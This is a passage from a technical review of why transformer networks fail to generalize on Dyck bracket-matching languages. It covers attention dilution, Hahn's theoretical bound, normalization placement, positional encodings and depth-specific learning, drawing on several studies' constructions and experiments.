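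The model also needs the position to recover the depth, however precise the reading is. For example, depth 1 at position 15 and depth 3 at position 45 both give 0.0667.

How much this matters depends on the task. Whether any closing bracket is legal depends only on whether the depth is zero. The average is exactly 0 at depth zero and positive at every other depth, so a threshold of 0 is correct at every position. But the margin shrinks as the position i grows, because the smallest non-zero depth gives an average of 1/i at odd positions and 2/i at even ones. A network with a slightly higher threshold of 0.01 would work on short strings but misclassify depth 1 as depth zero from position 101 onwards.

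Checking for the depth bound D is harder because the threshold has to change with position. With D = 10, the network must distinguish depth 10 from depth 8 at even positions, so the threshold needs to follow 9/i, where i is the position. At position 32, the averages for these depths are 0.3125 and 0.25, and a threshold of 0.28 separates them. At position 256, they are 0.039 and 0.031, and an average above 0.28 would require a depth of at least 72. A network that kept the old threshold would keep allowing opening brackets far past the bound.

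A result from Ebrahimi and colleagues fits this distinction. With one bracket type and no depth bound, a network only needs to check whether the depth is zero, and all of their networks handled longer strings well. With two types, transformers without a start symbol failed on most longer strings. But the second type also requires the network to look up the top of the stack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting depth.

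### The bracket lookup

Suppose the stack top scores γ points more than each of the other n − 1 visible tokens. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so one can set the competitors' scores to 0 and the stack top's score to γ. Each competitor then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and

weight on the stack top = exp(γ) / (exp(γ) + n − 1).

For γ = 6, exp(γ) is about 403. The stack top gets 93 per cent of the attention among 32 tokens, 61 per cent among 256 and 28 per cent among 1,024. Its share falls below half at about 400 tokens, when the other tokens outnumber exp(γ). To keep the share constant, γ has to grow with the logarithm of n, by about 0.7 each time the length doubles. Keeping 93 per cent among 1,024 tokens would take a γ of about 9.5.

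Real competitors don't all score the same. If competitor j is γⱼ points behind, the weight on the stack top is

1 / (1 + sum of exp(−γⱼ) over all competitors).

A single token that scores half a point below the stack top takes as much attention weight from it as 245 tokens that score six points below. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, earlier opening brackets at the same depth score almost as high as the stack top. For such a head, the number of near-matches can matter more than the length of the string.

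A loss of weight does not always cause an error either. Suppose a string has 1,024 tokens and two bracket types, and a head averages +1 for round brackets and −1 for square ones. A round bracket at the top of the stack with 28 per cent of the weight contributes +0.28. If the other brackets are a random mixture of types, their contributions nearly cancel, typically leaving about 0.03, so the average stays clearly positive and the network still predicts a round closing bracket. But if the string is one round opening bracket followed by 511 empty square pairs, `([][]...[]`, the square brackets contribute about −0.72. The average is then −0.43, and the network wrongly predicts a square closing bracket.

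Random test strings rarely look like that. The falling percentages therefore overstate how well many weak competitors explain failures on random strings, and a few near-ties explain them better. The string lengths also support this. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 126. If the stack top has an advantage of 6 over every competitor, it gets 89 per cent of the weight at 50 tokens and still gets 76 per cent at 126. A trained head's advantage may be smaller than 6, but only measuring its scores could show that.

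### Hahn's bound on the influence of one token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a theorem about dilution in soft-attention transformers with fixed weights. Replacing one token other than the last in an input of length n changes the final output by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the weights and the number of layers.

The proof begins with the attention scores. Because the weights and the input vectors have limited size, every score lies between −A and A for some number A. The greatest possible advantage of one token over the others is then 2A, and the lookup formula gives a ceiling on its weight:

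exp(2A) / (exp(2A) + n − 1) ≤ exp(2A) / (n − 1).

In the first layer, the vector at the replaced token may change a lot, but this affects other positions only through attention, with a weight of order 1/n. The MLP can magnify the change by no more than a fixed factor. In the next layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of one large change, with a weight of order 1/n, and many changes that are already of order 1/n, so the total is again of order 1/n. Since the number of layers is fixed, the change at the last position is also of order 1/n.

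Bracket matching requires a much larger change in output when one token changes. The strings `([]` and `[[]` differ only in their first token, but the legal closing bracket is `)` after the first string and `]` after the second. There are long pairs like this as well, and a transformer's outputs for the two strings in such a pair become almost identical as n grows. Hahn proved that the cross-entropy loss on two-type brackets, which penalizes low probability on the correct next token, therefore stays above its optimum by a fixed amount on long enough prefixes.

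The theorem limits how low a network's loss can go, but it does not limit its accuracy. A network that gives the right closing bracket a probability of 50.1 per cent and the wrong one 49.9 per cent has a high loss, though a test that takes the most probable bracket would count its answer as right. Hahn explains that proving limits on accuracy as strong as his results for hard attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

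He also stresses that the result is asymptotic. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, provided its weights, heads or layers can grow with it. The bound can also be loose. If scores range from −5 to 5 (A = 5), exp(2A) is about 22,000, and one token among 126 can still receive over 99 per cent of the weight. The theorem therefore does not force a failure at the lengths in the bracket experiments. But the weakening it describes grows with length, and it would affect a trained network with small scores at shorter lengths.

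Hard attention avoids dilution, but Hahn proved that hard-attention transformers cannot recognize even Dyck-1 at unlimited length. By fixing a small fraction of the tokens, he could make every head attend to them, so that the output depended on only a bounded number of the remaining tokens, but counting requires all of them. One-hot attention would therefore fix the lookup but prevent the model from counting depth. Hahn's result does not apply to the hard-attention network of Yao and colleagues because that network only has to handle a bounded depth.

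### Recovering the depth from an average

A BOS token solves part of the problem, because the output of a uniform head that marks only BOS depends only on the position. With BOS at position 0, this BOS reading is 1/(i + 1) at position i. The depth reading, with the value 0 for BOS, is depth/(i + 1), so the ratio of the depth reading to the BOS reading is the depth. At depth 1 and position 15, both readings are 0.0625 and the ratio is 1. At depth 3 and position 45, the depth reading is almost the same, 0.0652, but the BOS reading is 0.0217 and the ratio is 3.

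The network can separate depth 10 from depth 8 without carrying out the division. The MLP can subtract nine times the BOS reading from the depth reading and use the sign of the difference, which is +1/(i + 1) at depth 10 and −1/(i + 1) at depth 8. The threshold then moves with the position while the weights stay fixed, but the margin still shrinks as i grows.

As in the two-layer network, layer normalization can cancel the common factor, here 1/(i + 1), leaving only the direction of the vector (depth, 1). Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, use this to build a three-layer network that generates Dyck-k with no depth bound and no positional encoding. They use RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting the mean.

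The first layer constructs a position signal. If a head gives BOS a score of a and each of the i brackets so far a score of 0, BOS receives exp(a)/(exp(a) + i) of the weight and the brackets share the rest. The ratio of the brackets' share to BOS's share is i/exp(a), which normalization can turn into a point on a circle at the angle arctan(i/exp(a)). The second layer computes the depth. The third finds the latest suitable position at the current depth and retrieves the matching closing bracket, or attends to BOS if nothing is open.

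Hahn's bound does not apply to this network because his argument assumes that every step magnifies small differences by at most a fixed factor, whereas normalization multiplies a vector of size 1/n by about n to restore it to size one. Hayakawa and Sato credit this observation to earlier work, including that of Yao and colleagues.

As with the layer-norm hash, large depths are close together. The directions of (1, 1) and (2, 1) are 18 degrees apart, while those of (10, 1) and (11, 1) are only half a degree apart. Neighbouring positions also get closer together as position increases. With exp(a) = 100, they differ by about 0.46 degrees near position 50 and by about 0.006 degrees near position 1,000. Normalization thus makes the depth signal independent of length but leaves it weaker at greater depths. The dilution account could therefore explain failures on deeper strings even when their length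 stays the same.

Where the normalization takes place also matters. If a vector contains the depth reading alongside token features of ordinary size, those features dominate its length, and normalizing the whole vector hardly enlarges the depth reading. Yao and colleagues and Hayakawa and Sato avoid this by normalizing inside the MLP, after a linear map that can remove the other features. Common transformers normalize before or after the attention and MLP steps. Hayakawa and Sato leave open whether their proofs need the unusual placement, and they assume infinite precision. They also tested the placement in practice, using language models with 124 million parameters, each trained once on Wikipedia text. It gave a perplexity of 19.17 (lower is better), compared with 19.11 and 19.44 for the two common placements and 21.25 for a model without normalization.

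The BOS token may be unnecessary. Hayakawa and Sato prove that, under a mild condition on the embeddings, a causal transformer can produce its own start signal whenever the first two tokens differ. In their training experiments on eight bracket types, adding BOS made no noticeable difference, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had found a very large one. If a network can produce the signal itself, BOS probably helped in the earlier experiment by making a solution easier to learn rather than by making one possible.

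### Counting brackets in C-RASP

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, go further for one bracket type. They define C-RASP, a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts and combine the results with "and" and "not". Every C-RASP program, including their seven-line program for Dyck-1, compiles into a soft-attention transformer that works at any input length without positional encodings.

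| Line | Value at position i | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open(i) | number of `(` up to i | count openings |
| Close(i) | number of `)` up to i | count closings |
| V(i) | true if Open(i) < Close(i) | detect a closing bracket without a partner |
| Violations(i) | number of positions up to i where V is true | remember earlier violations |
| M(i) | true if Violations(i) = 0 | no prefix went below depth zero |
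| B(i) | true if Open(i) = Close(i) | current depth is zero |
| D(i) | true if M(i) and B(i) | accept the string |

The string `())(` shows why the program counts violations as well as brackets.

| Position | Token | Open | Close | Violations | Balanced | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | `)` | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |

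The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program still rejects it because the third bracket had nothing to close. Yang and Chiang add three rules for predicting the next token. An opening bracket is always legal before the end of the string, a closing bracket is legal if there are more openings than closings so far, and the string may end if D is true.

The compiled transformer faces the same dilution as any other. A head with uniform attention can only store a count C as C/(i + 1). The solution relies on the fact that counts are whole numbers. To test whether C₁ ≤ C₂, the MLP computes

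(C₂ − C₁ + ½) / (i + 1)

and clips the result to the range from −½/(i + 1) to +½/(i + 1), taking 1/(i + 1) from the BOS token. Since C₂ − C₁ is a whole number, the numerator is always at least ½ or at most −½. The clipped value therefore sits exactly at one end of the range, positive for true and negative for false. At position 999 the two ends are only 0.001 apart.

The MLP also clips every other entry of the vector to the same two values. All entries then have equal size, and standard layer normalization scales them to exactly +1 or −1, however long the string. No special placement inside the MLP is necessary, because no larger entry remains to drown out the signal. Clipping erases the counts, so the program must finish using them before the normalization. Two layers are enough for Dyck-1, since its program only nests one count inside another.

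Dilution therefore does not prevent a transformer from counting brackets at any length, at least with exact arithmetic. This also holds with a depth bound D, because an opening bracket is legal if Open − Close is less than D, and the compiled network can represent D as D/(i + 1).

Yang and Chiang suspect, but do not prove, that no C-RASP program can handle two bracket types at unlimited depth. The lookup needs to find earlier positions at the current depth, and a C-RASP count cannot compare the depths of two positions. If the depth is bounded, counting is enough, because the program can treat each level separately. For level 2, for example, it counts the round brackets that open at depth 2 and subtracts the round brackets that close back to depth 1. If the string has no errors so far, the difference is 1 when the bracket now open at level 2 is round, and 0 otherwise. Repeating this count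 for every type and level identifies the top of the stack without any head that attends to a single token.

A network trained on Dyck-(k, D) could thus avoid the lookup and the loss of weight on the stack top that comes with it. But it would need up to k × D separate differences, and it would have none for levels beyond D. If a trained network worked this way, averaging would not be the reason it failed on deeper strings.

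### Normalization in trained networks

Training may not find a solution even when one exists. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* comes closest to testing whether dilution limits trained networks. It starts with a simpler problem than brackets, in which a network reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not on the list. The paper's theorem covers a single layer with uniform attention and no normalization. If the network scores every absent token more than C points above every listed one for lists of one or two tokens, and a further balance condition holds, then the guaranteed gap for a list of s tokens is 2C/s.

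The ranking thus stays correct at every length, but the probabilities get worse as length increases. With C = 10, the guaranteed gap is 10 points for two tokens, which makes an absent token about 22,000 times as probable as a listed one. For 20 tokens, the gap is 1 point and the ratio is only about 2.7. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* proposes normalizing the attention output, which cancels the factor 1/s.

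The bracket experiment compares four placements of normalization. Pre-norm normalizes the input of each attention or MLP step. Post-norm normalizes the running vector after each step adds its result. Peri-norm normalizes both the input and the output of each step, as well as the final vector from which the network predicts a token. The fourth placement is peri-norm with the token embeddings also normalized.

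The test used 100 transformers with two layers, four heads and 64 dimensions. They trained on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens, for 100,000 batches of 64, or 6.4 million strings. Each network used rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The learning rate and other settings varied at random, so the comparison covers both well tuned and badly tuned networks. The measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true next-token probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the network puts all its probability on illegal tokens.

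On strings longer than those in training, peri-norm did best and pre-norm worst. The ranking was the same with other numbers of bracket types and other depth bounds. One would expect this if attention outputs shrink with length and normalization restores their size.

A second measurement fits the dilution account. With smaller depth bounds, the predicted probabilities were further from the true ones, and the paper suggests that the end-of-string token caused this error. Yet peri-norm networks reliably gave complete strings a higher end-of-string score than incomplete ones. A network can rank strings correctly and still get the probabilities wrong, just as a check for depth zero can keep the right threshold while its margin shrinks.

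The evidence is still indirect, because the experiment did not measure the depth signal inside the bracket networks or show that it shrank less under peri-norm. The placement of normalization also affects how stably a network trains, so the peri-norm networks may simply have learned a better solution. Averaging the network's weights during training improved the best results a little further. That technique reduces training noise but does not change the averaging in attention, so dilution is unlikely to account for all the errors.

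One limit of normalization comes from the small constant that implementations add to the mean square before taking the root. The study drew this constant at random between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴. If all the entries of a vector have size 1/i at position i, a constant of 10⁻⁴ exceeds their mean square beyond position 100, where normalization no longer fully restores the signal. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, this happens only beyond position 100,000.

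Rescaling also enlarges everything in the head's output by the same factor, which is enough when a depth reading is small but correct. In the lookup example with 511 square pairs, it would only make −0.43 more negative, and the network would still predict the wrong bracket. The lookup needs larger differences between scores before softmax. Other researchers have proposed multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length. With this change, a head's advantage of 6 among 32 tokens becomes 12 among 1,024 tokens, and the weight on the stack top rises from 93 to over 99 per cent. Without it, the weight falls to 28 per cent.

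### Failures at equal length

The view that averaging weakens the signal is least able to explain errors on strings no longer than the training strings. Valle and Reid held length fixed and trained answer-only networks only on deeper strings, and the networks still failed on most of the shallowest ones. This view predicts no failure there, because the heads had no more tokens to average over than in training, and small depths are the easiest to tell apart after normalization.

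Hayakawa and Sato's training experiment separates averaging from another possible cause of the failure, positional encoding. They trained transformers on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 tokens, with and without positional encoding, and tested them on strings of 701 to 840 tokens. They measured how much of the probability on closing brackets went to the correct one, averaged over five training runs. Networks with positional encoding were more accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the longer strings, while the accuracy of networks without it dropped only slightly.

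Networks with and without positional encoding average over the same number of tokens. Between positions 700 and 840, the gap between neighbouring depth readings shrinks by only a sixth, and if the stack top has an attention score advantage of 6, its weight falls from 37 to 32 per cent. Changes this small could explain the slight loss of performance without positional encoding, but not the much larger loss with it.

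## The view that positional encoding decides

In Hayakawa and Sato's experiment, networks with a positional encoding performed differently from networks without one. The positional view offers an explanation for this gap, which averaging does not explain. A network may have learned a sound way to match brackets and still fail on longer strings, because their position signal takes values that never occurred in training.

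Both steps of bracket matching can depend on position. The depth count needs it to turn an average into a depth, and the lookup needs it to pick the latest of several opening brackets at the current depth. A bad position signal can cause errors in either step, even when a string nests no deeper than the training strings. If bad position signals are the main cause of the failures, errors should begin soon after the last position reached in training, and changing the encoding should change where they begin. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain errors at positions that were common in training.

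### Absolute encodings

An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector or number. The learned version is a table of vectors. Training adjusts a vector only when some string reaches its position, so the vectors beyond the longest training string keep their random starting values. On longer strings, the network adds these random vectors to the token embeddings, which can affect anything that later steps compute from the sum, including whether a token is an opening or closing bracket.

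Suppose each untrained position adds a random error of typical size 0.1 to a count in which every bracket should contribute +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the count is typically off by 1 after 100 untrained positions and by 2.6 after 700. Possible depths at a given position are two apart, so an error of 1 is enough to confuse one with another. Random vectors also make the lookup less reliable, because they carry no information about which bracket came later.

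A sinusoidal encoding has a value for every position. It consists of sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and the long waves cause the problem. The standard encoding with 30 dimensions has 15 wavelengths, ranging from about 6 to about 34,000 positions. Seven are longer than 700 positions, so strings of up to 700 tokens never contain a full cycle of those waves.

One of these waves has a wavelength of about 2,900. Its sine rises throughout the first 700 positions, peaks near position 729, then falls, and at position 1,400 it returns to its value at position 58. A head could learn to treat a higher value as "more recent" and make no mistakes in training. In a string of 1,400 tokens, the same head would treat a bracket at position 729 as more recent than one at position 1,390. Trained heads can combine several waves, so their actual errors may be less regular.

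A single number proportional to the position increases along the whole string. If that number is i/n, where i is the position and n is the true length of the string, the same value can stand for different positions in strings of different lengths. For example, 0.5 is position 50 in a string of 100 tokens and position 500 in a string of 1,000, so the network cannot convert an average into a depth using i/n alone. The gap between the values of neighbouring positions also shrinks as the string grows.

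The fixed divisor of 6,000 that Yao and colleagues used in training avoids both problems. Position 50 has the same value in every string, and neighbours always differ by 1/6,000. Longer strings do produce values not seen in training, since position 700 gives about 0.12 and position 1,400 about 0.23, but an attention score that rises linearly with position keeps rising. With this divisor, the lookup in the two-layer construction would keep selecting the right bracket until the stack top lay about 12,000 tokens back, where the amount added to the score for recency would exceed the amount added for being an opening bracket.

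### Rotary encoding and distance biases

Other encodings represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares nine encodings, including several of this kind. The longest training strings had 66 tokens, the longest test strings had 514, and each attention head had 32 dimensions. These figures are enough to work out what each encoding supplies at distances not seen in training.

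Rotary encoding splits a head's query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them. A head with 32 dimensions has 16 pairs, of which 11 need more than 66 positions for a full turn, and one of those takes about 199. If a head relies on this pair alone to score nearby brackets higher, the score falls steadily with distance up to 66 tokens. Beyond 99 tokens it rises again, and a bracket 199 tokens back scores as high as one next to the current position. A search for the nearest bracket could then return a much older one of the same depth.

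Rotary encoding affects the depth count less. A head can attend uniformly by setting its queries and keys to zero, so rotating them has no effect, and rotary encoding does not change the values. The BOS token can supply the position. YaRN, a variant of rotary encoding, makes the slow rotations even slower when a string is longer than those in training. This brings the angles for large distances back towards those seen in training, but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

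The remaining encodings attach a number or a vector to each distance.

| Encoding | How it represents distance | What happens beyond the training distances |
|---|---|---|
| T5 bias | one learned number for each of 32 distance ranges, with no distinctions past 128 | the last few ranges keep their starting values |
| Shaw | learned vectors for distances up to 16, shared by everything further away | nothing new, but brackets further back have no order |
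| DeBERTa | learned vectors for distance, in 256 ranges, which interact with token content | vectors for the new distances keep their starting values |
| ALiBi | a fixed penalty on the score, proportional to distance | the penalty keeps growing in a straight line |

ALiBi looks like the safest choice for the lookup, because a nearer bracket gets a smaller penalty at any length. It is awkward for the depth count, which needs every bracket to have equal weight. With four heads, the standard penalties per token are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. Even under the smallest penalty, the oldest token has 78 per cent of the newest token's weight in a string of 66 tokens and 13 per cent in a string of 514. A network might learn to correct for the smaller difference in weight at training lengths, but the same correction would be far too small on the longer strings.

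### Networks without an encoding

A NoPE network has no position vectors, so none can be untrained. With a BOS token, it can compute the position from the weight that a head with uniform attention gives to BOS, which is one over the number of tokens so far. On longer strings, this weight falls below its training range, from a minimum of 0.015 in strings of 66 tokens to 0.002 in strings of 514. The network therefore still has to extrapolate, but from a smoothly changing number instead of an untrained vector.

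Without BOS, a NoPE network cannot even distinguish depth 1 from depth 4 in the string `((((`. Every token has the same embedding, and averaging identical vectors in attention leaves them unchanged, so all four positions have identical vectors after every layer. In Dyck-(1, 4), another opening bracket is legal at depth 1 but illegal at depth 4. The network gives the same output at both depths, so it must be wrong at one of them, whatever its weights.

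Hayakawa and Sato's theorems show the same limitation. Five layers are enough to recognize Dyck-k with BOS, but without it their recognition proof uses nine layers and guarantees only a success probability of at least 1 − 1/k. Removing BOS also increases the number of layers in their generation proof from three to seven and limits the proof to strings whose first two tokens differ.

### Three encodings on strings twice as long

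In 2021, Yao and colleagues ran the earliest study covered here that directly compared positional encodings on bounded brackets. They trained causal transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on ones of 701 to 1,400 tokens. The depth bound stayed at 10, so the test measured only length generalization. The networks had one attention head, 30 dimensions and between one and ten layers. Each used learned vectors, sine and cosine waves, or the single number i/6,000, where i is the token's position, as its positional encoding.

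With two or more layers, all three encodings gave near-perfect accuracy on new strings of the training lengths. On the longer strings, only i/6,000 kept accuracy near perfect, even with ten layers. Yao and colleagues explain that training had never adjusted the learned vectors for positions 701 to 1,400 and had never exposed the network to the wave values at those positions.

This is good evidence that the encoding matters, because the networks shared their task and architecture, but it is weaker evidence about which property of the encoding matters. Yao and colleagues added the vectors and the waves to the token embeddings but kept i/6,000 in a separate entry, where changes in the position signal don't alter the information about bracket type and openness. They did not test a network with the waves in separate entries, which would show whether the advantage comes from the separation or from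 the linear form of i/6,000.

Yao and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers with the positional encoding i/6,000 on 16 languages, one for each combination of 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a depth bound of 3, 5, 10 or 15. The longest training strings ranged from 84 tokens for a depth bound of 3 to 1,620 for a bound of 15, and the test strings were up to twice as long. For each language, they chose the best learning rate and network width from a small search with two runs per setting. Accuracy was above 99.9 per cent at training lengths and above 94 per cent on the longer strings in all 16 languages.

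These percentages come from a much more lenient measure than whole-string scores. A prediction counts as correct if the matching closing bracket gets more than 80 per cent of the probability that the network assigns to closing brackets. The measure ignores whether the network detects that the depth has reached zero or the bound D. It also weights each distance between a bracket and its partner by how often it occurs, so short distances count most. With a bound of 10, roughly 55 per cent of closing brackets come immediately after their opening bracket and require no search. If a network gets all of those right and scores 94 per cent overall, its accuracy on the rest is about 87 per cent.

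In the same experiments, the transformer first exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on the longer Dyck-(8, 10) strings with 30 dimensions, while the LSTM needed 50. On the three languages that demanded the most memory, such as Dyck-(128, 15), the LSTM stayed below 80 per cent even at training lengths. A transformer of the same small size did well once the position signal changed, so its failure with learned vectors or waves was not due to a general lack of capacity.

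An encoding that extrapolates well on brackets can do worse on natural text. Yao and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia text. The final validation loss was 1.55 with the single number and 1.31 with learned vectors (lower is better). In a similar test, GPT-2 models, which read from left to right, had the same loss curves with no encoding as with learned vectors. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which already gives the model some information about position.

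### Shifted positions and a preference for recent tokens

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) also found that removing the positional encoding improved length generalization on Dyck strings. Together with Hayakawa and Sato's result, this makes it unlikely that the benefit depends on one training setup. The paper compares two encodings on a related task, tracking a walker on a row of nine cells. Sinusoidal and linear encodings did about equally well at the training length of 40, but the sinusoidal one did significantly worse at length 80.

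The same paper describes a training method that separates unfamiliar positions from unfamiliar lengths. For each batch, it adds a random whole number up to 400 to every position before computing the encoding. The network then trains on encodings for positions in the hundreds without seeing a string that long. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* concludes that positions unseen in training are a main obstacle to length generalization. But random shifts make it harder to count depth. Position 20 may carry the encoding of position 320, so the network can no longer get the number it must multiply the average by from the encoding, and has to get it from elsewhere.

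Another remedy in that paper fixed length generalization on Dyck by combining a preference for recent tokens, like ALiBi's, with a scratchpad on which the network writes intermediate results. The scratchpad also changes what the network must compute in one pass, so this result is weak evidence that the preference for recent tokens would work on its own.

### Nine encodings compared

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports the broadest search. It covers Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, each with a depth bound of 4, a bound of 8 or no bound. For each language, the study trained 135 networks, one for each combination of three sizes, nine encodings and five random seeds. The sizes were two layers with 64 dimensions, four with 128, and eight with 256. The encodings were sine waves, rotary encoding, YaRN, the four distance encodings in the table above, NoPE, and NoPE with an added BOS token. The search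 did not include learned absolute vectors or i/n, so it cannot confirm Yao and colleagues' best result.

Each network trained on 8,192 strings of 8, 16, 20, 24 or 32 bracket pairs. The tests went up to 256 pairs, eight times the longest training strings. For a given number of pairs, all strings within the depth bound were equally likely. The study used the same whole-string score as Ebrahimi and colleagues. A network passed at a given length if it got 90 per cent of strings right, and it counted as reaching 256 pairs only if it passed at every tested length up to 256.

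This score makes the pass mark stricter for longer strings. If errors are independent, a network can make up to 1.6 errors per thousand positions and still pass at 32 pairs, but only 0.2 per thousand at 256 pairs.

Only one network, a medium-sized one using NoPE with BOS, reached 256 pairs on Dyck-1 without a depth bound. The other four seeds of the same configuration failed. No network reached 256 pairs on Dyck-2 without a bound, or on either language with a bound of 4.

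One success is weak evidence for the positional view. Thirty of the 135 networks had no encoding, so even if the encoding made no difference, the one success would still have a 22 per cent chance of being among them. Removing the encoding is also far from enough, since 29 of those 30 networks failed. The result doesn't show that the extra BOS token helped either, because every string in these experiments already began with a start symbol, which gave the plain NoPE networks a reference token too.

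The success fits with Yang and Chiang's counting program for Dyck-1, which compiles into a transformer with a BOS token and no positional encoding, the configuration that succeeded. But the study did not examine whether the trained network counts brackets this way. Different encodings did best on its other tasks. Sine-wave encodings generalized when the network had to report the symbol at a given position, and distance encodings generalized when it had to find what had followed the previous occurrence of a symbol. The effect of an encoding therefore depends on what the network has to compute, and theories of which encoding should suit which task are only beginning to appear.

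### Two easy misreadings

The same study also tested networks on new strings of the length they had trained on. The two sets of results seem to contradict each other.

| | Tests at the training length | Tests on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | rotary only | nine encodings |
| Network | 4 layers, 256 dimensions | three sizes |
| Training lengths | one length per network, from 8 to 256 pairs | 8 to 32 pairs, mixed |
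| Training strings | 256 to 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Training steps | 2,048 | 1,120 |
| Dyck-1, no bound | solved up to 64 pairs | solved up to 256 pairs |
| Dyck-2, no bound | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved at 256 pairs |
| Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, bound of 4 | solved up to 256 pairs | not solved at 256 pairs |

The one success on unbounded Dyck-1 at 256 pairs is in the second column, where the networks never trained on strings that long, but the shorter training strings may not be the reason. That network had no positional encoding (NoPE), while all the networks in the first column used rotary encoding. Mixed lengths may also have helped, because a network can then no longer tell from the position where the string ends. Finding out which difference matters would require training NoPE networks directly on 256 pairs.

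The rotary networks are also evidence that positional encoding is not the whole explanation. At 128 pairs and more, those that failed on unbounded Dyck-1 still got 20 to 33 per cent of strings right. A network that treats the depth as zero only at the start and the end would get about 25 per cent right, and it can do this from position alone when all strings have the same length. The failing networks probably missed most returns to depth zero inside the string, even though every training string had covered the same positions.

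A failure on longer strings also does not prove that an encoding cannot generalize. Training lasted only 1,120 steps with batches of 256 strings. The networks in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* trained on over 20 times as many strings, counting repeats. Every encoding and size also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The comparison shows which networks found a general solution quickly under one training recipe. With longer training, more of them might succeed, or the ranking might change.

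### Why the bounded language did worse

On the longer strings, Dyck-1 with a depth bound of 4 was harder than Dyck-1 without a bound, although the bounded version never requires counting past 4. This may be because a network needs the moving threshold from the discussion of averaging to detect depth 4, but not to detect depth zero.

If this is right, only the bounded language needs an accurate position signal. NoPE would then suit unbounded Dyck-1 because the task hardly requires position. This is an inference, because *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports whole-string accuracy, which does not show whether the errors occur at depth 4.

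The study's sampling method suggests another explanation. An unbounded random string of 256 pairs has an average depth of about 13 and returns to depth 0 only about three times. Most of its positions are so far from 0 that even a crude check for 0 gives the right answer. With a bound of 4, a string of the same length reaches depth 0 and depth 4 about 40 times each. At every even position the depth is 0, 2 or 4, and each has a different set of legal next tokens. The network must distinguish these nearby depths more than 250 times without a mistake, so even the check for 0 is harder in bounded strings.

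The two explanations predict different errors. A threshold that fails to move would produce errors mainly at depth 4, where the network would keep allowing opening brackets. If the number of close distinctions is the problem, errors should also be common at depth zero.

Yao and colleagues' results do not contradict the failure on bounded strings. They scored only the type of closing brackets, so a network could lose track of the depth bound entirely without lowering its score. Their test strings were also only twice as long as the training strings, not eight times as long.

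### Language models

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* also gave the bracket tasks to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of 12 pairs each. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, on strings of 8 to 128 pairs. None of them reached 90 per cent at 128 pairs on Dyck-1 or Dyck-2, with or without a bound. (Gemini did not take the bounded Dyck-2 tests.)

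With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the study's other tasks at the largest size but still failed on brackets. The study cautions that the scoring is probably the reason. The model had to list the legal next tokens after every prefix, which means 257 lists for a string of 128 pairs, and one mistake in any list made the whole answer wrong. A model that understood the nesting could still make a mistake in an answer that long.

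Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to cause these failures. A string of 256 brackets is short compared with the texts these models train on, so its positions are among the most common in their training data.

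## The view that models learn each training depth separately

The third explanation is that the network learns each training depth separately. Training on Dyck-(k, D) covers only depths 0 to D. The network may learn a separate code for each depth, or tie particular heads or layers to particular depths, and so have no code, head or layer for depth D + 1. Errors would then begin at a certain depth rather than at a certain length or position, and even a string of a few tokens could cause them.

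### Why training might produce separate codes

To find the top of the stack, an attention head has to match the current depth with the depth of an earlier opening bracket. This works with any set of depth codes in which each code matches itself better than it matches the others, so the codes don't have to follow any order. Attention can easily distinguish vectors at right angles to one another, so training should favour orthogonal codes if the network is wide enough to hold them.

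Training would not create a code for depths that are absent from the training strings. If one unit in the first MLP responds only at depth 7, gradient descent can adjust it because the training strings reach that depth. With D = 10, a unit that responds only at depth 11 never switches on during training, so its weights receive no gradient. The same is true of the entry for an unseen position in a table of learned position vectors.

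The training strings also give the network little practice at depth D. In Dyck-(20, 10), a bracket that opens at depth 10 must close immediately, so the last token alone determines the answer. A deeper test string can put many brackets inside a pair at depth 10. To close that pair, the network must look further back for the opening bracket, which it never had to do at that depth in training.

Networks that use a separate part for each depth would similarly run out of parts on deeper strings. The level-by-level construction, which uses one layer per level, would have no layer for the next level, and a network with a separate counter for each bracket type and level would have no counter for it.

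The alternative is a graded code, which changes steadily as depth increases. An MLP that has fitted a smooth curve through eleven depths will probably continue it a short way past the last one, by an amount that depends on the weights. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues with D = 10, the code reaches the end of its quarter circle at depth 11, because the count includes the BOS token. The network can therefore tell depth 11 from depth 10, but not from depth 12 or beyond. The layer-norm hash has no such limit, but its codes move closer together as depth increases.

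### The errors each code predicts

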